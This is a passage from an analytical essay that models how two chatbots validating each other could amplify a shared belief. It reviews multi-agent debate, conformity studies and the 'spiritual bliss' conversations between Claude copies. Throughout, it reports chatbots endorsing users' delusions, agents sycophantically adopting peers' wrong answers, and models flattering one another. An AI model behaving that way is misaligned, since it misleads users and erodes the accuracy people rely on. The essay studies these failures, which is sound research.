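where σ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability. We found three solutions. The pair can settle at about 16 per cent or at about 94 per cent, with a tipping point near 33 per cent. An average user and chatbot have only one resting state with the same estimates, in which the user endorses a delusion in 6 per cent of her messages and the chatbot in 12 per cent.

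The first few exchanges show where the difference comes from. We calculated the chance that the next message endorses the delusion after both speakers have endorsed it in each of their messages so far:

| Endorsements so far by each speaker | Next message, if a chatbot writes it | Next message, if a user writes it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 5% |
| 1 | 41% | 16% |
| 2 | 66% | 29% |
| 3 | 78% | 40% |

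The average user resists more at every stage, which stops the loop from sustaining itself. The fitted equation also shrinks differences between the two chatbots. At the tipping point, one pass through the equation multiplies a rise shared by both chatbots by 1.25 and a gap between them by 0.54.

We then moved the estimates to the ends of their 95 per cent confidence intervals:

| Estimates used | Low state | Tipping point | High state |
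|---|---|---|---|
| Averages | 16% | 33% | 94% |
| Baseline at its lower limit | 7% | 58% | 89% |
| Baseline at its upper limit | None | None | 96% |
| Partner's influence at its lower limit | 13% | 45% | 90% |
| Partner's influence at its upper limit | None | None | 96% |
| Self-influence at its lower limit | 13% | 57% | 83% |
| Self-influence at its upper limit | None | None | 97% |
| Both influences at their lower limits | 12% | None | None |
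| The paper's other version | 12% | None | None |

The high state survives all six changes to a single estimate, but the low state disappears in three of them. If we treat the errors in the estimates as independent, there is roughly a 55 per cent chance of two stable states, a 40 per cent chance of only the high one and a 5 per cent chance of only the low one. These odds ignore a more serious problem, which is that the two versions of the paper disagree. But in the version without a high state, raising the chatbot's baseline from 7.2 to 7.7 per cent would create one.

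Two average chatbots therefore seem to be near a threshold, but the data can't establish which side they are on. Random variation would also make the two states harder to tell apart in real transcripts, as it does for a user and a chatbot.

### Three assumptions behind the numbers

The calculation assumes that a model answers another model as it answers a user. Shapira and colleagues provide some support for this. They told models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would, and the user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases, which suggests that models defer even without a person to please. However, an unsupported claim moved the models more when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, and Luthra saw signs that models scrutinise other agents more than they scrutinise humans. Models also vary too much for one coefficient to describe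 them all. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78 per cent of the time.

Someone also has to introduce the claim. The baseline of 7 per cent comes from conversations in which the user had often set the topic, so there is no reason to expect two chatbots planning a holiday to start at that level. Part of the chatbot's baseline in the equation probably reflects the user, because it varies a lot between participants (standard deviation 0.82) even though at least ten of the nineteen mostly used the same model, GPT-4o. A pair of chatbots has only the low state when the baseline is one standard deviation below average, and only the high state when it is one above.

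The third assumption, that coefficients from distressed users' logs apply to other conversations, is the hardest to defend. Leaving out logs without delusions makes endorsement look more common than it is in ordinary use. By our calculation, the high state disappears if the baseline is below about 4 per cent, or if the true self-influence is about a fifth weaker than the estimate. A shared topic could easily have inflated the estimate by that much.

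### No sleep, shared errors and perhaps no private belief

A user's belief may fade after she closes her laptop, because she may sleep, lose interest or talk to a friend. A paused transcript doesn't change, so fading in a pair of chatbots depends on the number of messages, not the hours between them. Two chatbots can also go around the loop much faster. At a loop gain of 1.1, they would reach tenfold growth in roughly four minutes if each trip takes ten seconds, compared with 50 minutes for the user and chatbot.

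Two models talking to each other also lack a friend who might object, so a developer would have to add a dissenter. Kumarappan and Mujoo tested a model against a group arguing for the wrong answer. When they added one model that argued for the correct answer, the rate at which the tested model gave in fell by 54 to 73 percentage points.

Two copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Batra and colleagues had three copies debate questions on which they initially disagreed. After twelve rounds, the three were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when each copy reconsidered alone. In the saturating model, shared errors give both partners a similar starting lean, so the two leans cancel less. If each lean has a typical size of 1, their average has a typical size of 0.71 when they are independent and 1 when they are identical.

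Copies can also drift together without validating each other, though a transcript of the drift could look like mutual sycophancy. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports simulated groups in which the average opinion of easily influenced agents fell from 0.50 to 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to 0.01 with Llama-4-Scout. The agents consistently misread one another's positions in the same direction, and the errors accumulated.

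The separation between belief and statement may also not hold when a second model replaces the user. A user can play along with a chatbot while privately doubting it. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked for something comparable inside language models. They found a pattern of internal activity that separated true answers from false ones, then tracked it through role-play conversations. The pattern reversed for questions about the topic of the conversation, so that false answers registered as true, but it stayed roughly the same for general facts. The reversal occurred even when the researchers replayed a conversation that another model had written.

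Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model may be adopting a role that the conversation calls for. If so, the chatbot has no separate doubt about the claim that could later moderate its output. The evidence for this is indirect, because the pattern might reflect the role rather than anything we would call a belief. The distinction hardly matters for the equations, which use only the probability of the next message.

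### Predictions that could fail

If the loop amplifies, a pair's final position should depend on its opening position. Researchers could start the same two models many times, with openings that range from firm support for a claim to firm rejection, and plot the final position against the first. Yang uses this kind of plot to distinguish averaging, which gives a slope near 1, from a model's built-in opinion, which gives a slope near 0. We expect a loop with a tipping point to give a slope above 1 near that point, because small differences at the start become large ones.

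Yang's results on numerical ratings of debatable claims showed slopes near 1, which counts against amplification in that setting. Groups of Claude and GPT-5.5 agents ended about 46 points closer to rejecting the claim that the Earth is flat than averaging would predict. A fair test therefore needs claims on which the models have no strong opinion.

Repeated runs from a balanced opening should also produce two clusters of outcomes with few in between. Each claim needs its own set of runs, because pooling a claim that models always accept with one they always reject would produce two clusters without any loop. A single cluster for one claim wouldn't be enough to reject the prediction. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) models large populations that choose between two words, and finds that for most combinations of model and words, either both outcomes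 are stable or only one is. The prediction fails if the outcomes for balanced claims form a single cluster that moves smoothly as the opening becomes stronger. The simulated groups in *Bayesian Belief Layer* behaved this way when the researchers raised the share of committed agents from 5 to 40 per cent, although the researchers had also set how stubborn the other agents were.

Finally, a high state should survive a brief correction. Suppose the pair starts at 94 per cent and each chatbot writes one message that doesn't endorse the delusion. We calculate that the next message is still 66 per cent likely to endorse it. On average, the pair returns to the high state after three such messages from each chatbot but falls to the low state after four. In the fitted equation, a correction is only a missing endorsement, so a forceful correction might work sooner.

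If a single correction reliably ended the exchange permanently, the estimate of self-influence would be far too high for these two models. Deleting the transcript should end that influence completely. If the models returned to the same claim in a new conversation, with no memory and no prompt to raise it, the cause would have to lie in their training.

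## What conversations between models show

The loop equations predict that two chatbots that validate each other will stop disagreeing and that, past a threshold, any leaning they share will grow. Several groups have recorded exchanges between models that are relevant to these predictions, although most were studying something else. The results differ so much between models that the models' names and dates matter.

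### Confidence that rises against an opponent

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) staged three-round policy debates between ten models released in 2024 and early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. After each of its own speeches, a model privately stated its chance of winning. These are the average ratings:

| Set-up | Opening | Rebuttal | Closing |
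|---|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 73% | 78% | 83% |
| Two copies of one model | 64% | 69% | 75% |
| Two copies, told that their chance is exactly 50% | 50% | 56% | 57% |
| Two copies that see each other's ratings | 64% | 69% | 74% |

The two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning a debate should add up to 100 per cent. In 62 per cent of the debates between different models, both sides' final estimates were above 75 per cent. Human college debaters also overrate their chances, with an average estimate of 65 per cent in an older study that Prasad and Nguyen cite, but their estimates vary much more.

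The model's confidence seems to reinforce itself, but validation can't be the cause, because the partner argues against the model in every round. The model's own speeches are a more likely cause. By the closing rating, it has read three of its own speeches and two of its opponent's. If each of its own speeches adds a fixed amount to its log-odds of winning and each opposing speech subtracts a fixed amount, we calculate from the averages for two copies that a model's own speech adds 0.58 and its opponent's subtracts only 0.32, even though the two copies' speeches should be equally good on average. This calculation assumes that models start from even odds, and it doesn't fit the copies that were told their chances, whose first speech added nothing.

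A language model's estimate of its chance of winning also differs from conviction in the loop models' sense. Prasad and Nguyen assigned the sides, so a language model could become surer of winning without becoming surer that its side was right.

### Debate as a martingale

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Debate or Vote*. They model debate as a martingale, a random process whose expected next value equals its current value. An agent's belief in the right answer can rise or fall in any one debate, but on average it doesn't change.

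In their model, each agent keeps a count for every possible answer. It picks its own answer at random in proportion to the counts, then adds one for each answer it sees, including its own. Suppose two copies each start with six counts for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so both are 60 per cent sure. We worked through one round:

| Answers given | Probability | New belief in the right answer |
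|---|---|---|
| Both right | 36% | 8 of 12, or 67% |
| One right, one wrong | 48% | 7 of 12, or 58% |
| Both wrong | 16% | 6 of 12, or 50% |

The average is still 60 per cent. The copies have counted their own opinions as evidence, which is persuasion bias, but on average the error favours neither answer. Later rounds matter less because the counts keep growing. By our calculation, belief typically ends up about 14 percentage points from where it began and hardly ever gets close to certainty.

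The theorem applies only if an agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it listens to, including itself. Identical copies that all see the same answers meet this condition.

Choi and colleagues tested the idea on two small models from 2024, with five copies answering questions from seven benchmarks. The average copy's accuracy stayed essentially flat from round to round. The group's voted answer did not:

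| Model | One copy alone | Vote before any debate | Vote after 2 rounds | Vote after 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

A vote among copies of a model helps when the copies make different mistakes. Letting them debate first probably makes the vote less useful because they come to share mistakes, even if each copy is right as often as before.

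These results also count against amplification on questions of fact. If debate had amplified the majority's first answer, nearly all the copies would have ended up with it, and their average accuracy would have climbed towards that of the first vote. Choi and colleagues added conformity by making Qwen agents keep any answer that matched the majority, which raised the accuracy of the vote after five rounds from about 71 to 75 per cent. Conformity is therefore not always harmful, since it preserves right answers when most agents start with them.

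### How both results can hold

Choi and colleagues tracked how often agents gave the right answer, while Prasad and Nguyen tracked each debater's estimate of its chance of winning. These measures can change independently. For example, a group's accuracy could stay at 60 per cent while every member became surer of its own answer.

The agents also had different roles. Agents in the martingale model count every answer equally, whoever gave it. A debater assigned one side has a reason to favour its own speeches over those of an opponent assigned the other side, so the theorem's condition fails.

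A flat average can also hide changes on individual questions. If 70 per cent of agents start out right on half of the questions and 30 per cent on the other half, amplification would move these shares to 100 and 0 per cent, and the average would stay at 50 per cent. This couldn't fully explain the flat line in the benchmark tests, because the first vote there was more accurate than the average copy, but it shows why average accuracy is a poor way to detect runaway belief.

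The results do conflict over whether models reason correctly about their own prospects. A rational debater can't expect to become more confident, so its estimate of its chance of winning should also be a martingale. But in debates between identical copies, confidence rose by an average of 11 points, which is inconsistent with a martingale.

### The slope of the majority curve

In De Marzo and colleagues' experiments on majority-following, each agent chooses between two options after reading a list of everyone else's current choice. With the options scored as +1 and −1, an agent's expected choice is tanh(β·m), where m is the group's average and β is fitted to the results. Near an even split this is about β·m, so β measures the loop gain, the factor by which one pass through the group multiplies a small majority.

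We calculated what happens to a 55 per cent majority if all the agents update at once:

| β | Start | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 52% | 51% | 51% | 50% |
| 2 | 55% | 60% | 69% | 82% | 93% |

At β = 2 the majority levels off at about 98 per cent. In the borderline case, the martingale, agents choose each answer with a probability equal to its support. Plotting that probability against support gives a straight line with a slope of 1, so a majority neither grows nor shrinks on average.

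De Marzo and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024. In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. A slope above 1 is enough for a lasting majority, but unanimity needs a slope of roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or about 2 for 50 agents.

For most models, the slope falls as the group grows. Llama 3 70B stops coordinating reliably at about 30 agents, GPT-4o at about 80 and GPT-4 Turbo at about 1,000. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* proves that the tanh rule can produce such a limit only if the slope falls below 1, and attributes the fall to how agents perceive a majority in a larger group. That explanation is plausible but unsettled, because De Marzo and colleagues found no major difference in performance on simple counting tasks as the lists got longer.

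Newer models also follow majorities. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), agents on a network chose colours while their incentives conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol and the older Mistral Large followed their neighbours most strongly, much as people do in similar experiments. But on one network GPT-5.6 Sol reached consensus in only 18 of 30 runs. When Mistral Large failed to reach consensus, most agents had settled into local majorities and a few kept switching. Strong conformity can therefore leave a group stuck in disagreement, which can't happen to a pair.

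β is not a suitable gain for two chatbots discussing a theory. It is the slope near an even split, and a chatbot with only one partner never faces a slight majority. The options were also arbitrary labels, whereas the benchmark questions gave the agents information besides each other's answers.

### Sycophancy or selective agreement

In multi-agent debate, models criticize each other's answers in order to improve them. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* measures sycophancy between agents and finds that it makes them agree before they reach the right answer, which can leave the group less accurate than a single agent. Either a debater or a judge can cause this by giving in. The finding fits the prediction that validation shrinks the gap between two speakers, but it doesn't show that their shared answer gets stronger.

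Sycophancy may not be why agents adopt their peers' wrong answers. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) examines agents that switch from a correct answer to an incorrect one after reading their peers' reasoning. A prompt that rewarded being correct over agreeing did not make these switches less common. Either the instruction was too weak to overcome a trained habit, or the agents found the wrong arguments convincing.

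Some of the switching may not be due to the peers, since a model can also change its answer because it was asked again. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) notes that earlier studies lacked controls to separate the effect of a prompt's structure from that of what the peers wrote. In its comparison, copies that corrected themselves in isolation did better than copies that debated without guidance.

Cau and colleagues offer a rival explanation in a 2025 paper whose title begins *Selective agreement, not sycophancy*. Ko and Geiping (2026) summarize the study in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*. By their account, Cau and colleagues simulated debates between copies of one model, and the groups converged through structured, asymmetric persuasion, with logical fallacies playing a measurable part.

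The two explanations imply different equations. A sycophantic agent moves equally readily towards its partner's position whichever side the partner takes. A selective agent moves readily towards some positions and resists others. Two selective agents would eventually agree on the position that attracts them, and how the conversation opened would matter less. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher has to pair the same agent with partners on both sides of a question.

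In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025), two agents start with assigned opinions on a five-point scale, discuss a topic such as climate change, and answer a question about their opinion after each round. The researchers estimate how far an agent's opinion moves for every combination of its own and its partner's position. They also use a negated version of each statement, which should help identify an agent that agrees with any statement it is given. The opinion question doesn't stay in the conversation, so measuring an opinion can't reinforce it.

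Plain averaging is still a serious alternative to both. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) fits the DeGroot and Friedkin-Johnsen models to agents' discussions of a neutral topic and reports that they describe the exchanges well. In neither model can opinions move outside the group's starting range. A good fit is weak evidence without a comparison to other models, however, and *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) notes that no earlier study had compared several opinion models across different language models under the same protocol.

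### Open discussions that settle down

Ko and Geiping provide some of the best evidence against runaway conviction. They had pairs of models, mostly from 2025, discuss 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, and asked each model for its stance after every turn. In one condition, two copies of a model talked without assigned sides, and their stances settled at a level typical of that model. Grok 4.1 stayed fairly supportive of the statements and Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed slightly opposed, but neither kept moving towards an extreme.

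This contradicts the simplest version of the loop, in which any shared leaning grows. It is compatible with a loop gain below 1, or with a built-in opinion to which a model keeps returning. The stance levels describe each model as a whole, so growth in opposite directions on different topics could have partly cancelled out. Developers have also probably trained models to be balanced on public controversies, which makes these an easier case than a user's private theory.

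When different models debated each other, Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to soften towards neutral whichever side they were assigned. GPT models assigned to oppose a statement sometimes came to support it, while Grok kept a strongly supportive stance. Other work that Ko and Geiping cite found that simulated groups converged on the scientific consensus because the models already leaned that way. The equations would represent a pull towards accurate views and a pull towards a developer's preferred tone in much the same way, as a constant push from outside the loop.

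Ko and Geiping also compared the messages themselves using embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers so that similar texts are close together. Across 17 pairs of different models, the final messages were on average 24 per cent closer together than when each model talked to a copy of itself. Those from GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano were 68 per cent closer, while those from Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash were very slightly further apart.

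Some models were also influenced more than others. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two thirds of the way towards its partner's usual end point, while Claude Haiku 4.5 moved only about a quarter of the way. Partners of Claude Haiku took up its habit of commenting on the conversation, and partners of GPT-4o mini became more flattering. The coupling constant k therefore depends on which two chatbots are talking.

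### "Spiritual bliss"

The most famous case of models escalating each other's responses comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report Anthropic published with the model in May 2025. Anthropic's researchers connected two copies of the model and gave them minimal instructions, such as that they had complete freedom. In 90 to 100 per cent of interactions, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and used spiritual or poetic language. By 30 turns, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, and some contained only emojis or blank space.

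The card gives no percentage for gratitude or for the final stage. Ko and Geiping say that more than 90 per cent of conversations went through the whole progression, but the card's figure covers only the turn to consciousness. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, Kyle Fish, the Anthropic researcher who studied the transcripts, recalls that basically all of them went through the same stages.

In an analysis of 200 of the conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared in every one, 96 times on average, and "love" appeared in 95 per cent. The folded-hands emoji appeared in 42.5 per cent and the Om symbol in 32 per cent. So nearly all the conversations turned to consciousness, but probably fewer ended entirely in symbols.

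Later models behave differently. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an online summary of Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the most common topic in 200 conversations per model, each 30 turns long:

| Model | Most common topic | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness | About 72% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness | About 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself | About 50% |
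| Claude Opus 4.6 | Performativity | About 46% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty | About 50% |

The 35 per cent figure for Claude Opus 4 is consistent with the earlier 90 to 100 per cent, because a conversation can touch on consciousness without having it as the main topic, and because the instructions were worded differently.

Models other than Claude also drift toward bliss in these conversations. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) ran 60-message conversations between copies of each of seven models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the spiritual or symbolic stage within the first half and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigned the stages using a scheme that already listed them in order, so the sequence may look tidier than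 it was.

### A stronger claim or a shared style?

The writer Scott Alexander has suggested that each copy reflects a slightly intensified version of the other's positive tone, so that a small bias compounds over many turns. This matches the loop model with a gain above 1. But the equations track a single number, which could measure how strongly the models endorse a claim or how spiritual their prose sounds, and a rising curve would look the same in both cases.

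The Claude Opus 4 conversations don't start from a claim that anyone could score. "All becomes One" may be a more extreme statement about consciousness than the opening questions, or it may be typical of a genre the models have slipped into. A chat-log model of the kind that Mehta and colleagues fitted would count the endings, the most extreme part of the transcript, as a recovery, because a message made only of emojis endorses nothing and would therefore register as a break from the delusion. Using their estimate of how fast a chatbot's influence on itself fades, we calculate that only about 7 per cent of that influence would be left after ten such messages.

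Two models can write more alike without moving closer in stance. Ko and Geiping found that the embeddings of Grok's messages became more similar to those of its partner's messages, but their stances stayed far apart. For Gemini and GPT models, stances softened as messages became more similar. A researcher who measured only message similarity would have concluded that all of these pairs were coming to agree.

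Lopez-Sola and colleagues come closest to checking whether opinions change too. They gave the models a questionnaire about what the world is like, with a finished conversation placed before it. Compared with no conversation, the models rated the world as safer and more alive and were less inclined to explain it mechanistically, so more than their vocabulary had changed. But the models had started out bleaker than people, and the conversations moved them closer to the human average rather than towards an extreme. The instructions that opened the conversations accounted for some of the change. A model that answers a questionnaire straight after a mystical dialogue may also be continuing in the same role.

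After these conversations, the models gave safe answers to dangerous requests more often, except where they already did so nearly every time, so the conversations did not make them less careful in general. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, harmful requests also succeeded less often after a conversation about arithmetic, so the spiritual content may not have mattered much.

Other observations suggest that a validating partner isn't necessary. During Anthropic's safety tests, Claude Opus 4 entered the bliss state within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of interactions, including one in which the other party was trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a conversation in which the user sent nothing but "hi". The model was confused for about seven turns, then told stories that grew more elaborate over the next 50 to 100, and eventually replied with one or two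 emojis. The user supplied no praise or ideas, so the build-up and collapse must have come mostly from the model's response to its own earlier messages. This fits the large self-influence estimated from human–chatbot logs.

Repetition is another ending that the equations don't describe. According to *Section 7*, a second summary of the same card, 55 per cent of Mythos Preview's conversations with itself end in circular talk about being unable to finish. The text of a stalled conversation has reached a fixed point, but this need not involve strong belief. The models in these experiments usually couldn't leave. When Anthropic let copies of Claude Opus 4 end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, with the usual gratitude but typically before any bliss. Some of the extreme results may therefore come from making two models continue after they have run out of things to say.

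### Where the predictions stand

| Prediction | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between two models shrinks | Mostly supported | Messages grow more alike and debates collapse into agreement, but Grok keeps its stance |
| A small shared leaning grows | Supported for arbitrary choices, contradicted for public controversies | Majority slopes above 1 in several models; stances that level off in Ko and Geiping's discussions |
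| A model's own messages raise its confidence | Supported, though not yet isolated | Rising confidence between opposed copies; escalation in reply to "hi" |
| Mutual validation causes the bliss state | Unsettled | It is common when copies talk, but it also appears with other partners and is rare in some models |
| The opening position decides where a pair ends up | Untested for claims on which models have no strong opinion | In open-ended talk, end points depend heavily on the model |
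| Repeated runs of a balanced conversation split into two clusters | Untested for pairs | The majority-following experiments used groups and arbitrary labels |
| A shared false belief survives a brief correction | Untested for two freely talking models | Relapses after correction come from conversations with simulated users who kept pressing the claim |
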